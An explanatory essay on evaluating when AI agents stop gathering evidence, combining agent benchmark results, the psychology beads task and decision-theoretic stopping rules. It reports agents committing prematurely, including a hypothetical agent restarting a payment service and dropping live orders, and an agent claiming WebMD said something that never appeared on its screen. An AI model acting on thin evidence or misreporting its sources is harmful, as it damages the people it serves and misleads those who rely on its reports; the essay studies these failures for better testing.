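# Testing Whether AI Agents Gather Enough Evidence Before They Commit

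## What it means for an agent to commit too early

An AI agent that searches, asks questions or runs tests must at some point decide it has enough evidence, and answer or act. It commits too early if it does so on too little evidence, but if it waits too long, it spends time and money on evidence that doesn't change what it does. Psychologists have studied the same decision in people since the 1960s with the beads task, in which a person draws coloured beads from a hidden jar and decides when to say which jar it is. They call the habit of deciding on very little evidence "jumping to conclusions", and doctors call a version of it "premature closure".

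Suppose an online shop's checkout starts to fail, and the company's agent is asked to find and fix the cause. The agent opens the payment service's log, finds a run of database timeouts, concludes that the payment service has hung, and restarts it. The restart drops the orders in progress, and checkout keeps failing because the fault is in the database, which several other services share. Those services' logs show the same timeouts, and the agent could have read one of them in a few seconds.

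### Agents, tool calls and trajectories

A large language model (LLM) is a program that takes in text and produces more text to follow it. It cannot open a log on its own, so developers turn it into an agent by wrapping it in a second program, the harness, which gives it tools such as a web search, a database query, a command line, or a way to put a question to the user. *I think “agent” may finally have a widely enough agreed upon definition* (Willison, 2025) settles on this definition: "An LLM agent runs tools in a loop to achieve a goal."

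The loop starts when the model writes a tool call, which is a request that names a tool and its inputs, such as the log tool and the payment service. The harness carries out the request and adds the result to the text that the model reads next. The model then writes another tool call or a final answer, which ends the loop.

On each pass through the loop, the agent therefore chooses between gathering more evidence and committing. It commits when it gives a final answer or takes an action it will not revisit, and so stops gathering evidence. In the shop example, that action is the restart. The agent's stopping rule is whatever determines this choice at each step. Usually nobody has written the rule down, and it results from the model's training, the instructions in the prompt and the limits of the harness.

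A trajectory is the full record of one attempt, including the reasoning, the tool calls, their results and the final answer. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* also calls it a "transcript" or "trace". Trajectories can be long. In *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch*, Fei, Liu and colleagues (2026) collected 800 trajectories from agents working on scientific research tasks, and these averaged 92 steps.

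### Stopping too early and stopping too late

Premature stopping means committing while further evidence is available and worth the resources needed to gather it. Over-searching means continuing to gather evidence after it has stopped being worth those resources.

Both errors also occur in tests on a real shop application. For *Cloud-OpsBench*, Wang, Yu and colleagues (2026) caused 754 faults in two working web applications, a shop and a train-ticket service. They recorded the output of twelve diagnostic tools for each fault and let agents investigate the recordings. Annotators listed the facts an investigation must establish to justify each diagnosis. Some agents looked at one abnormal service and stopped before checking any competing explanation. Others kept sending queries after they had seen decisive evidence, such as a setting that fixed the number of running copies of a service at zero.

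The obvious thing to measure is how many searches an agent makes. It detects neither error, as some of Wang and colleagues' results on the shop application show:

| Model | Steps per investigation | Calls repeating an earlier call | Investigations with complete evidence | Correct diagnoses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 5.6 | 0% | 39% | 68% |
| GLM-5.1 | 7.8 | 0% | 65% | 78% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 9.5 | 1% | 64% | 66% |
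| Qwen3-14B | 14.2 | 26% | 55% | 42% |
| Qwen3-8B | 15.8 | 45% | 19% | 21% |

GPT-5 repeated almost no calls but still stopped before gathering complete evidence in most cases. Qwen3-8B took nearly three times as many steps and gathered less evidence, because almost half of its calls repeated earlier ones. All five models have since had successors, which may stop at different points, but the problem with counting steps doesn't depend on which models were tested. The stopping point also depends on the program that organises the model's work. When the researchers kept GLM-5.1 and changed only that program, the share of complete investigations on the ticket application ranged from 36% to 81%.

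The right number of searches depends on how informative the evidence is, how hard it is to get, and how much harm a mistake would do. In the shop example, suppose (with invented figures) that after the first log the payment service is the culprit with probability 60% and the database with probability 40%. A second service's log would show timeouts 90% of the time if the database were at fault, and 10% of the time if the payment service were. If the agent reads that log and finds timeouts, it updates by multiplying each cause's probability by how often that cause would produce timeouts. This gives 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.36 for the database and 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.06 for the payment service. The database's share of the total is 0.36 / 0.42, or about 86%. This is its posterior probability, meaning how likely the hypothesis is given the evidence seen so far. If the log had shown no timeouts, the payment service's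 probability would have risen to about 93%.

Averaged over both possible results, reading the second log cuts the chance of restarting the wrong thing from 40% to 10%. If a wrong restart loses £1,000 in orders, reading the log is worth up to £300, and an agent that skips it has stopped too early. If a wrong restart costs nothing, the agent may as well restart and see. And if the second log would show timeouts equally often under either cause, reading it doesn't change the odds and is worth nothing.

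The same reasoning applies to quite different kinds of search. *Decision-Theoretic Stopping Rules for Document Screening* (2026) gives the example of a legal search in which an analyst's time costs £5 a document and each relevant document saves £200 in litigation. The search is worth continuing as long as the next document has more than a 1 in 40 chance of being relevant. If analysts were cheaper or relevant documents saved more, it would be worth reading further into the same pile.

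Over-searching can do harm beyond its cost. In *Over-Searching in Search-Augmented Large Language Models*, Xie, Gopinath and colleagues (2026) let OpenAI's o4-mini make from zero to 19 searches. Its accuracy on answerable questions jumped with the first search and levelled off at around seven searches. The cost per correct response kept rising, and the model got steadily worse at declining questions that have no answer.

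Testing for only one of the two errors will push an agent toward the other. Anthropic warns that a developer who checks only whether an agent searches when it should may end up with one that searches for almost everything. Anthropic itself needed many rounds of changes to get the balance right for web search in its assistant Claude. *Track, Rank, Crack* (2026) describes a similar problem in a question-answering agent. Given an organised memory of hypotheses and confidence levels, the agent began collecting confirmation for answers it could already have worked out, until it ran out of turns. A rule that forces an answer was added, but it had to be tuned because triggering it too soon cut investigations off before the evidence was sufficient.

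### Giving up, reasoning badly and lacking the knowledge

Three other failures look like premature stopping from outside, and more searching would cure none of them.

An agent that abandons a task or runs out of time has reached no conclusion. *Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) gave 17 models 46 long computing tasks with a 90-minute limit, and 63% of the runs made some progress without passing. The paper separates runs cut off by the time limit from runs in which the agent chose to stop after checking its work poorly. A voluntary stop is premature in the sense used here only if the agent had not gathered enough evidence. For example, an agent that declares a program finished without running the tests has committed too early to the claim that the program works, while one that stops with half the program unwritten has left work undone.

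An agent can also gather adequate evidence and draw the wrong conclusion from it. *Treating the Symptom, Missing the Cause* (Gogleva, Charman et al., 2026) tested seven models on simulated organisms with 20 made-up genes and a hidden fault to diagnose. Agents had enough budget to test every gene. The researchers knew the true mechanism, so they could identify the experiments that would distinguish the true fault from a rival explanation. Where such experiments existed, agents ran at least one before diagnosing in 91% of sessions. In those sessions they named the right fault 30% of the time, even though they typically ran 16 more experiments after the distinguishing one. Within each model, sessions with more experiments were no more likely to end in a correct diagnosis.

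The models' weak step was working out what each explanation predicts. When Gogleva and colleagues gave models a full experimental record and the result that each rival cause would produce, the models picked the right cause 88% to 100% of the time. When the models had to derive those predictions themselves, they were right only 51% to 74% of the time. This failure is not entirely distinct from premature stopping, because a result that rules out one rival can leave others possible. Agents that had both raised and lowered the true cause were right in 71% of sessions, against 4% for those that had changed it in only one direction, so a missing experiment may explain some of the failures. It is also possible that agents that already suspected the right cause tested it more thoroughly, and the data don't show which explanation is correct.

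Some questions have no answer to find. Xie and colleagues included questions such as who won the 2030 World Cup, which no search can answer before 2030, and how many eggs tigers lay, which rests on a false premise. An agent that names a winner should have declined to answer. It committed on insufficient evidence, but it did not stop too early, because no further evidence was available. More material can make this failure more common. In *Calibrated Enough to Know, Not Calibrated to Act* (2026), twelve models answered unknowable questions about sport 4% of the time when given no supporting evidence and 37% of the time when given the most.

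### Why the final answer hides the problem

Final-answer accuracy scores a lucky guess the same as a well-supported answer. If the payment service had been at fault, the agent in the shop would have read the same single log, made the same restart and scored full marks.

GPT-5 reached the right diagnosis with incomplete evidence in 33% of Wang and colleagues' shop cases, nearly half of the cases it got right. In one investigation of the ticket application, an agent saw that a service's connection to its database was refused at port 34001, and reported that the service was using the wrong port (a numbered address). It never looked up the database's actual port, 3306.

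The researchers also read 100 such trajectories, from GPT-5 and two other models, to check that their list of required facts was not the problem. In 73, the agent had stopped at an informative error message without tracing its source. In 22, it had guessed before ruling out other explanations, and in the remaining 5 it had found a valid route that the annotators had missed. Whether all 73 count as premature is debatable. An error message that nearly always goes with one fault may be enough evidence for a minor, reversible repair, and a list of required facts doesn't account for how much harm a mistake would do.

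Agents also commit too early in coding and web browsing. *AgentLens* (2026) examines 1,136 coding runs that passed their tests and classes 122 of them (10.7%) as "Lucky Passes", meaning correct patches produced by a weak process. Stopping early is only one of the weaknesses that qualify. *EVIDENT* (Nam, Cho and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that had to find out what the medical site WebMD tells readers about burnout. The agent replied that WebMD recognises burnout as a real medical condition, but it had reached only a page of search results with headings such as "Diabetes Burnout", and the statement it attributed to the site appeared nowhere on its screen.

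Running the agent several times and checking for agreement doesn't solve this. In *When Agents Commit Too Soon*, Mehta and Datta (2026) ran a Llama model ten times on each of 100 questions. On 21 of the 94 questions they could analyse, the model gave mostly the same answer from run to run and was almost always wrong. They also point out that settling early is a hazard because it prevents a correction the agent needed, not because it makes an answer wrong.

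An agent can also settle on an answer early and keep searching, which a count of its searches would not reveal. *SearchAtlas* (2026) describes an agent that settled on the musician Bruno Mars without support, then kept collecting facts about him even though some of them contradicted the question.

The alternative is to score the agent's trajectory as well as its answer. Wang and colleagues did this with a list of facts that the agent had to establish, by any route. Anthropic advises against checking that an agent followed particular steps in a particular order, because agents regularly find valid routes that the test's designers did not foresee. That is a sound objection to a fixed script, but it applies less to a list of facts, because the agent can choose its own steps.

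What a score fails to measure matters more once developers use the score to train a model. In supervised fine-tuning, they train the model on examples of the behaviour they want, such as complete investigations, so that it becomes more likely to behave that way. In reinforcement learning, the model tries tasks itself, each attempt receives a reward, and training strengthens the behaviour that received the most. If the reward depends only on the final answer, the lucky restart receives as much as the well-founded one. If searches also don't lower the reward, nothing in it discourages an agent from searching indefinitely. A penalty for each search gives the agent a reason to stop, but may make it stop too soon.

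This suggests that an evaluator should define enough evidence before running anything, because otherwise the agent's own stopping point tends to become the standard. The evaluator should then choose a test that can catch both committing too early and committing too late. The next step is to read the trajectories, because a low score may come from a flawed test. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 first scored 42% on one research benchmark. A researcher then found faults in the grading and the tasks, and the score rose to 95% after the company fixed them and made the harness less restrictive. The evaluator should also find out why the agent stopped where it did, because a step limit in the harness and a habit learned in training need different fixes. The evaluator should change the agent's behaviour only after these steps, and then run the same test again to see whether the agent has exchanged one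 error for the other.

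## What the beads task measures in people

The beads task is a simple test of when people stop gathering evidence and decide. Each piece of evidence is a coloured bead, there are two possible answers, and the person can answer at any time. Psychologists have used the task mainly to test whether people with delusions decide on less evidence than others do. On average, patients with psychosis decide after fewer beads than healthy people. Researchers still disagree about why, largely because very different causes can lead someone to decide after only a few beads.

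### How the task works

*Jumping to Conclusions Style along the Continuum of Delusions* (So and Kwok, 2015) used a typical version of the task. Each person saw two jars on a laptop, one with 85 orange beads to every 15 black ones and the other with 15 orange to every 85 black. The person then saw beads drawn one at a time from one of the jars, without knowing which. Each bead went back before the next draw, so the proportions never changed. After each bead, the person could either name the jar or ask for another bead. Earlier beads stayed on screen, so nobody had to remember them.

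The main score is the number of draws to decision. Researchers often also count the people who decide after one or two beads and classify them as jumping to conclusions.

Everyone in the study then did a harder version, with jars of blue and red beads in ratios of 60:40 and 40:60. Each bead in this version is much less informative. In the 85:15 version, one orange bead makes the mostly orange jar 85% likely, and a second raises that to 97%. In the 60:40 version, two blue beads make the mostly blue jar only 69% likely. To be 97% sure, a person would need to see about nine more blue beads than red.

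The task originally tested estimation rather than stopping. Phillips and Edwards (1966), in *Conservatism in a simple probability inference task*, asked people to estimate probabilities as evidence came in, and compared the estimates with the posterior probabilities given by Bayes' theorem, the rule behind the update in the shop example. People usually moved their estimates too little. When money depended on the estimates, people learned more and their answers varied less from person to person.

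Huq, Garety and Hemsley adapted the task in 1988 by letting people decide when they had seen enough beads. They tested 15 patients with active delusions, 15 patients with other psychiatric conditions and 15 healthy people. The deluded patients decided after seeing significantly fewer beads than the controls. Ross, McKay and colleagues (*Jumping to conclusions about the beads task?*, 2015) write that this result inspired a large literature. Garety, Hemsley and Wessely (1991) found a milder form of the same haste in people with delusional disorder.

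Huq and colleagues also noticed that, judged by Bayes' theorem, the deluded patients' early decisions were closer to the ideal than those of the controls, who looked overcautious. Later accounts of "jumping to conclusions" tend to leave this out. The patients were hasty compared with other people, but they did not necessarily have too little evidence.

### What the clinical studies found

Psychosis is a loss of contact with reality, often involving delusions, which are beliefs that contrary evidence doesn't shift. *Psychosis, Delusions and the “Jumping to Conclusions” Reasoning Bias* (Dudley, Taylor and colleagues, 2015) combined 55 studies of the beads task and close variants. People with psychosis took about 1.4 fewer beads than healthy people, and about 1.7 fewer than people with other mental health problems. In the studies that compared people with psychosis to healthy people, 48% of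 those with psychosis decided after one or two beads, against 29% of the healthy people.

The haste does not seem to be a general feature of mental illness. *'Jumping to conclusions' data-gathering bias in psychosis and other psychiatric disorders* (Siu, So and colleagues, 2016) analysed 46 studies and again found a moderate difference between people with psychosis and healthy people. For other disorders, the difference was not statistically significant without outliers, and the analysis found no effect in depression.

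Jumping to conclusions runs in families. Henquet, van Os and colleagues (2022), in *A replication study of JTC bias, genetic liability for psychosis*, gave the task to 4,068 people in Spain, Turkey and Serbia and defined jumping to conclusions more strictly, as deciding after a single bead. This was true of 52% of patients, 43% of their siblings and 17% of unrelated healthy people. The siblings had no diagnosis of a schizophrenia-type disorder, so illness and medication can't be the whole explanation.

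Taking fewer beads is linked much less strongly to delusions than to psychosis. Among people with psychosis, Dudley and colleagues found that those with current delusions took only 0.6 fewer beads than those without. The severity of delusions was not significantly related to the number of beads taken. Ross and colleagues obtained the raw data for 2,238 people who had done the task and filled in the Peters Delusions Inventory, a questionnaire with items such as whether the person ever feels that there is a conspiracy against them. The correlation between questionnaire score and number of beads taken was −0.10, where zero means no relationship and −1 a perfect inverse one. In the 263 people with current delusions, the estimated correlation was too imprecise to distinguish from zero.

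Later reviews disagree about how the bias relates to delusions. *Association of the jumping to conclusions and evidence integration biases with delusions* (2017) concludes that the bias is linked to delusions specifically, not just to a diagnosis of schizophrenia. *Jumping to conclusions and delusional ideation* (2025), which covers 42 studies and 7,604 people, finds no meaningful relationship between hasty decisions and scores for delusional thinking, either overall or within any group. It also finds that people with current delusions were hastier than the general population. Its two findings are compatible, because a group can be hasty on average even if its members with the strongest delusional thinking are no hastier than the rest.

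So and Kwok's study shows how this can happen. They compared 28 patients who had delusions with 67 people from the community, whom they split into two groups by how many delusion-like beliefs each person reported. If haste increased steadily with delusional thinking, the delusion-prone group should have been less hasty than the patients but hastier than the other community group.

| Group | Average beads, 85:15 | Average beads, 60:40 | Decided within two beads, 85:15 | Decided within two beads, 60:40 |
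|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patients with delusions | 1.8 | 2.3 | 93% | 79% |
| Delusion-prone | 5.2 | 9.3 | 20% | 9% |
| Not delusion-prone | 4.0 | 6.8 | 53% | 25% |

The delusion-prone people were no hastier than the others from the community, and on the easier version significantly fewer of them decided within two beads. The groups were small, and the patients had about three years less schooling, which could account for part of the gap between them and everyone else. The delusion-prone group also reported more delusion-like beliefs than the patients did, so the questionnaire's scores don't rank people by clinical severity.

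Comparing the two versions in the table also shows that the patients hardly adjusted their stopping rule to the quality of the evidence. When the beads became less informative, both community groups took at least two-thirds more of them, while the patients took only about half a bead more.

Not every study finds the basic difference. *Problems in measuring the JTC-bias in patients with psychotic disorders* reports on a version with fish instead of beads, in which 53% of 300 patients and 41% of 51 healthy people jumped to conclusions, a difference that was not statistically significant. But the healthy group was too small to rule out a gap as large as the one Dudley and colleagues found.

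### Why people might stop early

People may stop early because they find each extra bead tedious or stressful, even if drawing it carries no penalty. They may also sometimes stop at random. This noise lowers the number of beads they draw because a person who stops by accident can't resume. Someone with a 20% chance of stopping at random after each bead would draw five beads on average, even if they never intended to stop.

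The two explanations predict different patterns. If drawing another bead feels burdensome, people should stop earlier fairly consistently, whereas noise should make the same person sometimes stop on weak evidence and sometimes continue past strong evidence. Moutoussis and colleagues fitted computational models to the choices of patients with chronic schizophrenia and concluded that noise was the better explanation.

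Ermakova, Gileadi and colleagues (2019), in *Cost Evaluation During Decision-Making in Patients at Early Stages of Psychosis*, tested both ideas by changing the price of a bead. They gave 31 people with early symptoms of psychosis and 31 healthy volunteers four blocks of trials, in which beads were free, had a fixed price, or became more expensive with each draw. Patients took fewer beads overall, but the gap narrowed as beads became more expensive, as one would expect if patients were already behaving as though beads had a price. In the most expensive block, people still took more beads than an ideal reasoner would, so the gap didn't narrow simply because they had no room to take fewer.

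The researchers then estimated a felt cost per bead and a level of noise for each person. When beads were free, patients had a higher felt cost than the volunteers. Patients with more severe symptoms had a higher felt cost (a correlation of 0.6), but not significantly more noise. The evidence favours felt cost as the main cause, at least early in the illness. It doesn't rule out noise, because the patients' choices were also somewhat noisier, though the difference just missed statistical significance in a small sample. Moutoussis and colleagues' patients had chronic illness, so the main cause may change over time.

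A third explanation is that people weigh the evidence wrongly. If a single bead makes someone feel almost certain, stopping is sensible. To test this, an experimenter has to know what people believe after each bead, which the classic task doesn't always record.

Baker, Konova and colleagues, in *A distinct inferential mechanism for delusions in schizophrenia*, asked participants for a probability estimate before the first bead and after every draw. They analysed data from 24 patients and 21 healthy people. Each person started with $30, paid $0.30 per bead and lost $15 for naming the wrong jar. Patients with more severe delusions took more beads and relied more heavily on the beliefs they had formed from the first few. Baker and colleagues had expected this reliance to make people stop sooner. These patients may have taken more beads because someone who gives later beads little weight needs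 more of them to become confident.

Once the researchers adjusted for the severity of delusions, patients as a whole did take fewer beads than healthy people, and that reduction was associated with lower socioeconomic status. This would explain why studies that compare patients with healthy people find hasty decisions while studies of delusion severity mostly don't. The sample was small, however, and the result needs repeating. *A Bayesian model of the jumping-to-conclusions bias and its relationship to psychopathology* (2024) reports two online studies that are consistent with it. People with more delusional thinking updated their beliefs less, but this was not enough to explain hasty decisions.

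People may also decide early because they misunderstand the task, for example by thinking the experimenter wants a quick guess. Baker and colleagues list earlier studies that link low bead counts to misread instructions, cognitive impairment and a feeling of time pressure. If confusion explained the whole difference between patients and healthy people, practice should shrink it, but Dudley and colleagues found a larger difference in studies that included practice or repeated trials. The odds of deciding within one or two beads were nearly seven times as high for patients as for healthy people in those studies, compared with about three times as high in the others. However, only eight of the 21 studies in that comparison included practice or repeated trials, and practice made no significant difference to the average number of beads.

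Finally, experimenters may have treated the groups differently. An experimenter who knows the diagnosis might unintentionally prompt a patient to answer early. In *Rationale and protocol for a systematic review and meta-analysis*, Taylor, Hutton and Dudley (2014) planned to examine this risk, but they couldn't because only three of the studies they later collected had kept the experimenter from knowing who was a patient.

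Klevjer and Pfuhl (2023), in *The Effect of Situational Experiment Conditions on Hasty Decision Making*, tested whether the setting matters by giving the task to students either alone or in groups of six to ten. The average number of beads did not differ significantly, but significantly more of the students in groups decided within two beads, the conventional cut-off for a hasty decision. Only students who worked alone received money instead of course credit, so the effects of company and payment are hard to separate. Either could distort a clinical comparison if patients and controls do the task under different conditions, and readers usually can't check whether they did. Klevjer and Pfuhl cite a review of 35 studies, of which only three clearly reported the test conditions and 13 gave no information about them.

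### What the score leaves out

Experimenters usually fix the order of the beads in advance but tell people that the draws are random. Everyone sees the same sequence, so people differ only in how many beads they draw. But the quirks of that one sequence can affect the whole study.

So and Kwok's 60:40 sequence begins blue, red, red, blue, blue, red. The evidence is even after two beads and favours the mostly red jar after three, although the full sequence of 20 has more blue beads. A person who says "red" after three beads will be wrong despite reasoning correctly. The probability that the jar is mostly blue peaks at about 92% after the 14th bead and falls to about 84% by the 20th, so someone who takes every bead ends up less sure than someone who stopped at the 14th. With a new random order on each trial, these effects would average out.

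Many clinical studies use only one trial, or analyse only the first. A single trial cannot show whether an early answer reflects a strict habit, a lapse of attention or a misreading of the instructions. The two online studies from 2024 suggest that the task can be repeated, at least when the score is the number of draws, despite the worry that people would learn it and change their behaviour.

The classic task also sets no penalty for drawing a bead or making a mistake, so there is no correct number of beads to compare anyone with. Baker and colleagues point out that a person who guesses quickly also gets to leave sooner, which may be a reasonable use of their time. Klevjer and Pfuhl removed this incentive in another version of the task by making people see all ten pieces of evidence even after they had decided. In that version, testing people together or apart made no significant difference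 to how many decided early.

The beads task also can't show whether a person looks for evidence in the right place, because every bead is the same kind of evidence. *Advances in understanding and treating persecutory delusions* makes this point about standard tests of jumping to conclusions, and adds that people tend to look for evidence that confirms what they already believe. This limit matters more for agents than for patients. The agent in the shop could have read three more payment logs and still missed the fault in the database.

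### Uncovering squares and boxes

The information sampling task replaces the jars with a grid of 25 covered squares. Each hides one of two colours, and the person uncovers as many squares as they like before saying which colour is in the majority. The prize is fixed in one condition and shrinks with every uncovered square in another, so the experimenter can see whether people uncover fewer squares when each one reduces the prize. Psychologists use both this task and the beads task to study the tendency to decide quickly without sufficient evidence, which *Assessing Impulsivity in Humans and Rodents* (Esteves, Moreira and colleagues, 2021) calls reflection impulsivity.

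In the grid task, thirteen squares of one colour settle the answer, and uncovering another after that is over-searching by any standard. In the 85:15 and 60:40 beads tasks, no number of beads makes the answer certain, so it is harder to prove that anyone has continued too long. The grid's uncovered squares also stay in view, and the experimenter can calculate how likely the chosen colour was to be right when the person stopped. This probability is more informative than the number of squares uncovered, since ten squares split five and five support neither colour.

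In the similar box task, people open boxes one at a time, find a ball of one of two colours in each, and decide which colour is more common. *Jumping to conclusions and delusional ideation* includes studies that used the box task, the fish version and a version with survey answers, so its failure to find a link with delusional thinking isn't based only on the beads task.

### What to copy and what to avoid in a test for agents

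Baker and colleagues' version is a better model for testing an agent than the classic task. It uses four bead ratios (60:40, 75:25, 90:10 and 100:0) over 70 trials, so it can show whether a person gathers more beads when each one is less informative. So and Kwok needed both of their versions to show that patients barely adjusted how much they gathered, because on either version alone the patients would have looked merely hasty. Repeated trials also help distinguish a consistent rule from random stopping.

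Because the prices are explicit, we can judge whether a person stopped too early or too late. Suppose a person in the 90:10 condition draws two beads of the same colour. The matching jar is then almost 99% likely, and the remaining risk of losing $15 is worth about $0.18. The next bead costs $0.30, which is more than it could save. Now suppose the first two beads in the 60:40 condition are of different colours. The person has a 50% chance of being wrong, and one more bead would reduce it to 40%, which saves $1.50 on average. Stopping at two beads is right in the first case but a mistake in the second. The clinical cut-off would classify both as jumping to conclusions, so a tester should not judge an agent by a fixed number of searches.

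To make sure that people understood the task and had no reason to rush, Baker and colleagues also gave practice trials and a quiz beforehand, kept the beads on screen, and set a minimum session of 30 minutes so that guessing quickly wouldn't let anyone leave early. The 100:0 trials were a further check, because one bead settles the answer. A person who stops before seeing it or pays for more has either misunderstood the task or isn't concentrating. An agent needs equivalent checks, because a model that misreads the price of a search may stop at the wrong point even if its stopping rule is sensible.

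A count also can't serve as a diagnosis, even though Henquet and colleagues found a large difference between their groups. If we assume that 1% of a population has a schizophrenia-type disorder, and that people decide after one bead at the rates in that study, only about 3% of those who decide after one bead would have the disorder. An agent that answers after one search may likewise have overestimated the burden of searching, stopped at random, overrated what it found, misread its instructions, or found enough evidence.

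## Calculating how much evidence is enough

In the beads task, a tester can set the strength of the evidence, the penalty for drawing each bead and the penalty for a mistake, and then calculate when it is best to stop drawing. In most real tasks nobody knows the probabilities, so testers have to use rougher standards, each with its own errors.

### How sure the beads should make someone

Suppose a share p of the beads in one jar are orange, the same share in the other are black, and each jar is equally likely at the start. An orange bead is p/(1 − p) times as likely to come from the mostly orange jar as from the other. With 85:15 jars, that ratio is 0.85/0.15, or about 5.7, so each orange bead multiplies the odds on the mostly orange jar by about 5.7 and each black bead divides them by the same amount.

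An orange bead and a black bead therefore cancel out. All that matters is the lead, meaning how many more beads of one colour than of the other the person has seen. With a lead of d, the odds on the leading jar are (p/(1 − p))^d to 1, and its posterior probability is

1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)^d)

| Lead | 85:15 jars | 60:40 jars |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.85 | 0.60 |
| 2 | 0.970 | 0.69 |
| 3 | 0.995 | 0.77 |
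| 4 | 0.999 | 0.84 |

Ten orange beads and eight black ones are exactly as convincing as two orange ones, so a person who has drawn 18 beads may know no more than someone who has drawn two.

Someone may have a reason to favour one jar before drawing any beads. Being 85% sure at the outset is equivalent to having seen one bead from the 85:15 jars. *How Much Evidence Should One Collect?* (Heesen, 2013) proves that this initial confidence changes how many beads a person needs to draw, but not how sure they should be before stopping.

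### Adding the cost of beads and mistakes

Suppose a right answer scores 1, a wrong one scores 0, and each bead drawn subtracts c from the score. A person who stops as soon as the lead reaches d always answers with a lead of exactly d, so their accuracy, A, is the posterior probability for that lead in the table above.

The average number of draws takes one more step. Each bead moves the lead toward the true colour with probability p and away from it with probability 1 − p, which is an average movement of 2p − 1. The person finishes d beads ahead on the right side with probability A and d beads ahead on the wrong side with probability 1 − A, so the average distance covered is d(2A − 1). Dividing the distance by the average movement per bead gives

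average draws = d(2A − 1) / (2p − 1)

The expected score is A minus c times this number. For the 85:15 jars, the results are:

| Stop at a lead of | Accuracy | Average draws | Best rule when a bead costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (guess at once) | 50% | 0 | more than 0.35 |
| 1 | 85% | 1 | 0.071 to 0.35 |
| 2 | 97.0% | 2.68 | 0.016 to 0.071 |
| 3 | 99.5% | 4.24 | 0.003 to 0.016 |

The boundaries come from comparing neighbouring rows. Waiting for a lead of two instead of one raises accuracy by 0.12 and requires 1.68 more beads, so it is worthwhile as long as the penalty per bead is less than 0.12/1.68, or 0.071.

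Someone who follows the lead-of-two rule decides after exactly two beads about three-quarters of the time, because the first two beads usually match. Clinicians would classify those decisions as jumping to conclusions, but over a wide range of prices per bead, no other rule does better.

Higher stakes justify surprisingly little extra evidence. At 85:15, each one-bead increase in the lead divides the odds of a mistake by 5.7. Even if a mistake is 100,000 times as bad as having to draw another bead, the best rule is to stop at a lead of seven, which takes ten beads on average. Heesen shows that if a mistake is no more than 13 times as bad as drawing a bead, nobody should draw more than one, however informative the beads are. If it is up to 100 times as bad, waiting for a lead of more than four is never best. These limits assume that there are two possible answers and that every piece of evidence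 is equally strong, and an agent can rarely count on either.

Weaker evidence doesn't always call for more of it either. With the price fixed at 0.02 per bead, the best rule changes with the jars as follows:

| Jars | Best lead | Average draws | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90:10 | 2 | 2.4 | 98.8% |
| 75:25 | 3 | 5.6 | 96.4% |
| 60:40 | 2 | 3.8 | 69.2% |
| 55:45 | 1 | 1 | 55% |
| 51:49 | 0 | 0 | 50% |

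When each draw carries a penalty, the best number of beads to draw first rises as the beads become less informative, then falls, eventually to zero. A tester who expects an agent to search more whenever its sources get worse will therefore sometimes mark the right behaviour as wrong. The patients in So and Kwok's study drew barely more beads at 60:40 than at the more informative 85:15, and whether that was a mistake depends on the penalty for each draw, which the task didn't specify.

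Two experiments with people also set the charge for each extra piece of evidence at 2% of the loss from a mistake, and people gathered too little evidence in one and too much in the other. In *Delusion-Proneness and ‘Jumping to Conclusions’*, van der Leer, Hartig and colleagues showed 112 students fish from one of two lakes with 75:25 mixtures, paid them 100 points for naming the right lake and charged them 2 points per extra fish. The students stopped about 2.6 fish too early on average, and so lost over 80% of what they could have gained by following the best rule instead of deciding after one fish. In Baker and colleagues' experiment, both patients and healthy people drew more beads than an ideal reasoner would.

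The choice of sequences may explain part of the difference. Van der Leer and colleagues analysed five sequences that they had arranged so that the lead reached three only at the fifth, seventh or ninth fish, which left plenty of room to stop early. By the formulas above, a student facing random sequences would lose less than 2 points out of 100 by always stopping at a lead of two instead of three, and about 12 by always deciding after the first fish. A tester should therefore report how many points an agent lost by stopping when it did, as well as how many searches it was from the best stopping point.

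### The trap of looking one step ahead

Suppose a person has drawn one orange bead from the 85:15 jars, is 85% sure of the orange jar, and is considering drawing exactly one more bead before deciding. The second bead will be orange with probability 0.745, which would make them 97% sure. Otherwise it will be black, and they will be back at 50%. Their average accuracy after the second bead would be 0.745 × 0.970 + 0.255 × 0.5 = 0.85. They were already 85% sure, so the second bead appears to have no value.

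But they don't have to decide after a black bead. They can keep drawing until one colour leads by two, which raises their accuracy to 97% for an average of 1.68 more beads. At a price of 0.05 each, those beads cost 0.084 and add 0.12 to the expected payoff. The second bead is valuable because the person can keep drawing after seeing it, and a calculation that ends at that bead leaves this out.

An agent that checks only whether the next search would change its answer makes the same error. After one log points to the payment service, any single further result may be too weak to change the agent's answer, even though two or three together would be enough.

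*Psychological Models of Deferred Decision Making* (Busemeyer and Rapoport, 1988) shows that a person who looks m observations ahead never waits for a lead larger than m, so someone who looks slightly further ahead can still stop too early. In one of the paper's experiments, students diagnosed imaginary patients with a test that was right 65% of the time. Each test cost a quarter of a cent and each mistake cost 25 cents, so it was best to stop at a lead of four. Someone who looked only one test ahead would diagnose after the first test, at an average cost of 9 cents per patient in tests and mistakes. Waiting for a lead of four lowers that average to 4.8 cents.

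The students often waited for leads of more than four, so they weren't making this error. Their choices best fitted a rule of stopping once the expected loss from deciding was no greater than the total price of the tests so far plus the next one. That rule counts money already spent, which should not affect the decision. It also lowers the standard of evidence as the search goes on. Earlier experiments had found people doing this, sometimes so much that they decided when the evidence was evenly split.

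An agent is sometimes right to lower its standard of evidence as it goes on. If every observation costs the same and many remain, the required lead should stay constant. It should fall if observations become more expensive or the agent is close to the limit on them. When Busemeyer and Rapoport doubled the price with each test, the best rule required a lead of two after two tests, one after three or four, and none from the fifth onward. Testers should therefore check whether an agent was about to run out of turns before marking it down for accepting weaker evidence late in a trajectory.

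### Wald's sequential probability ratio test

Stopping at a fixed lead is a special case of the sequential probability ratio test, developed by the statistician Abraham Wald. His *Sequential Tests of Statistical Hypotheses* (1945) addresses testing a hypothesis when observations arrive one by one. After each observation, the tester calculates how many times more likely all the evidence so far is under one hypothesis than under the other, and stops when this ratio rises above an upper threshold or falls below a lower one. Among all tests with the same error rates, this one needs the fewest observations on average, a result that TU Berlin's *Wald's Sequential Probability Ratio Test (SPRT)* calls the Wald–Wolfowitz optimality theorem.

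The tester can set the thresholds from the error rates they will tolerate. For an error rate of 5% in either direction, the likelihood ratio has to reach about 19. Two beads of the same color from the 85:15 jars give a ratio of 32, which is enough. The 60:40 jars require eight more beads of one color than the other, which takes 37 beads on average.

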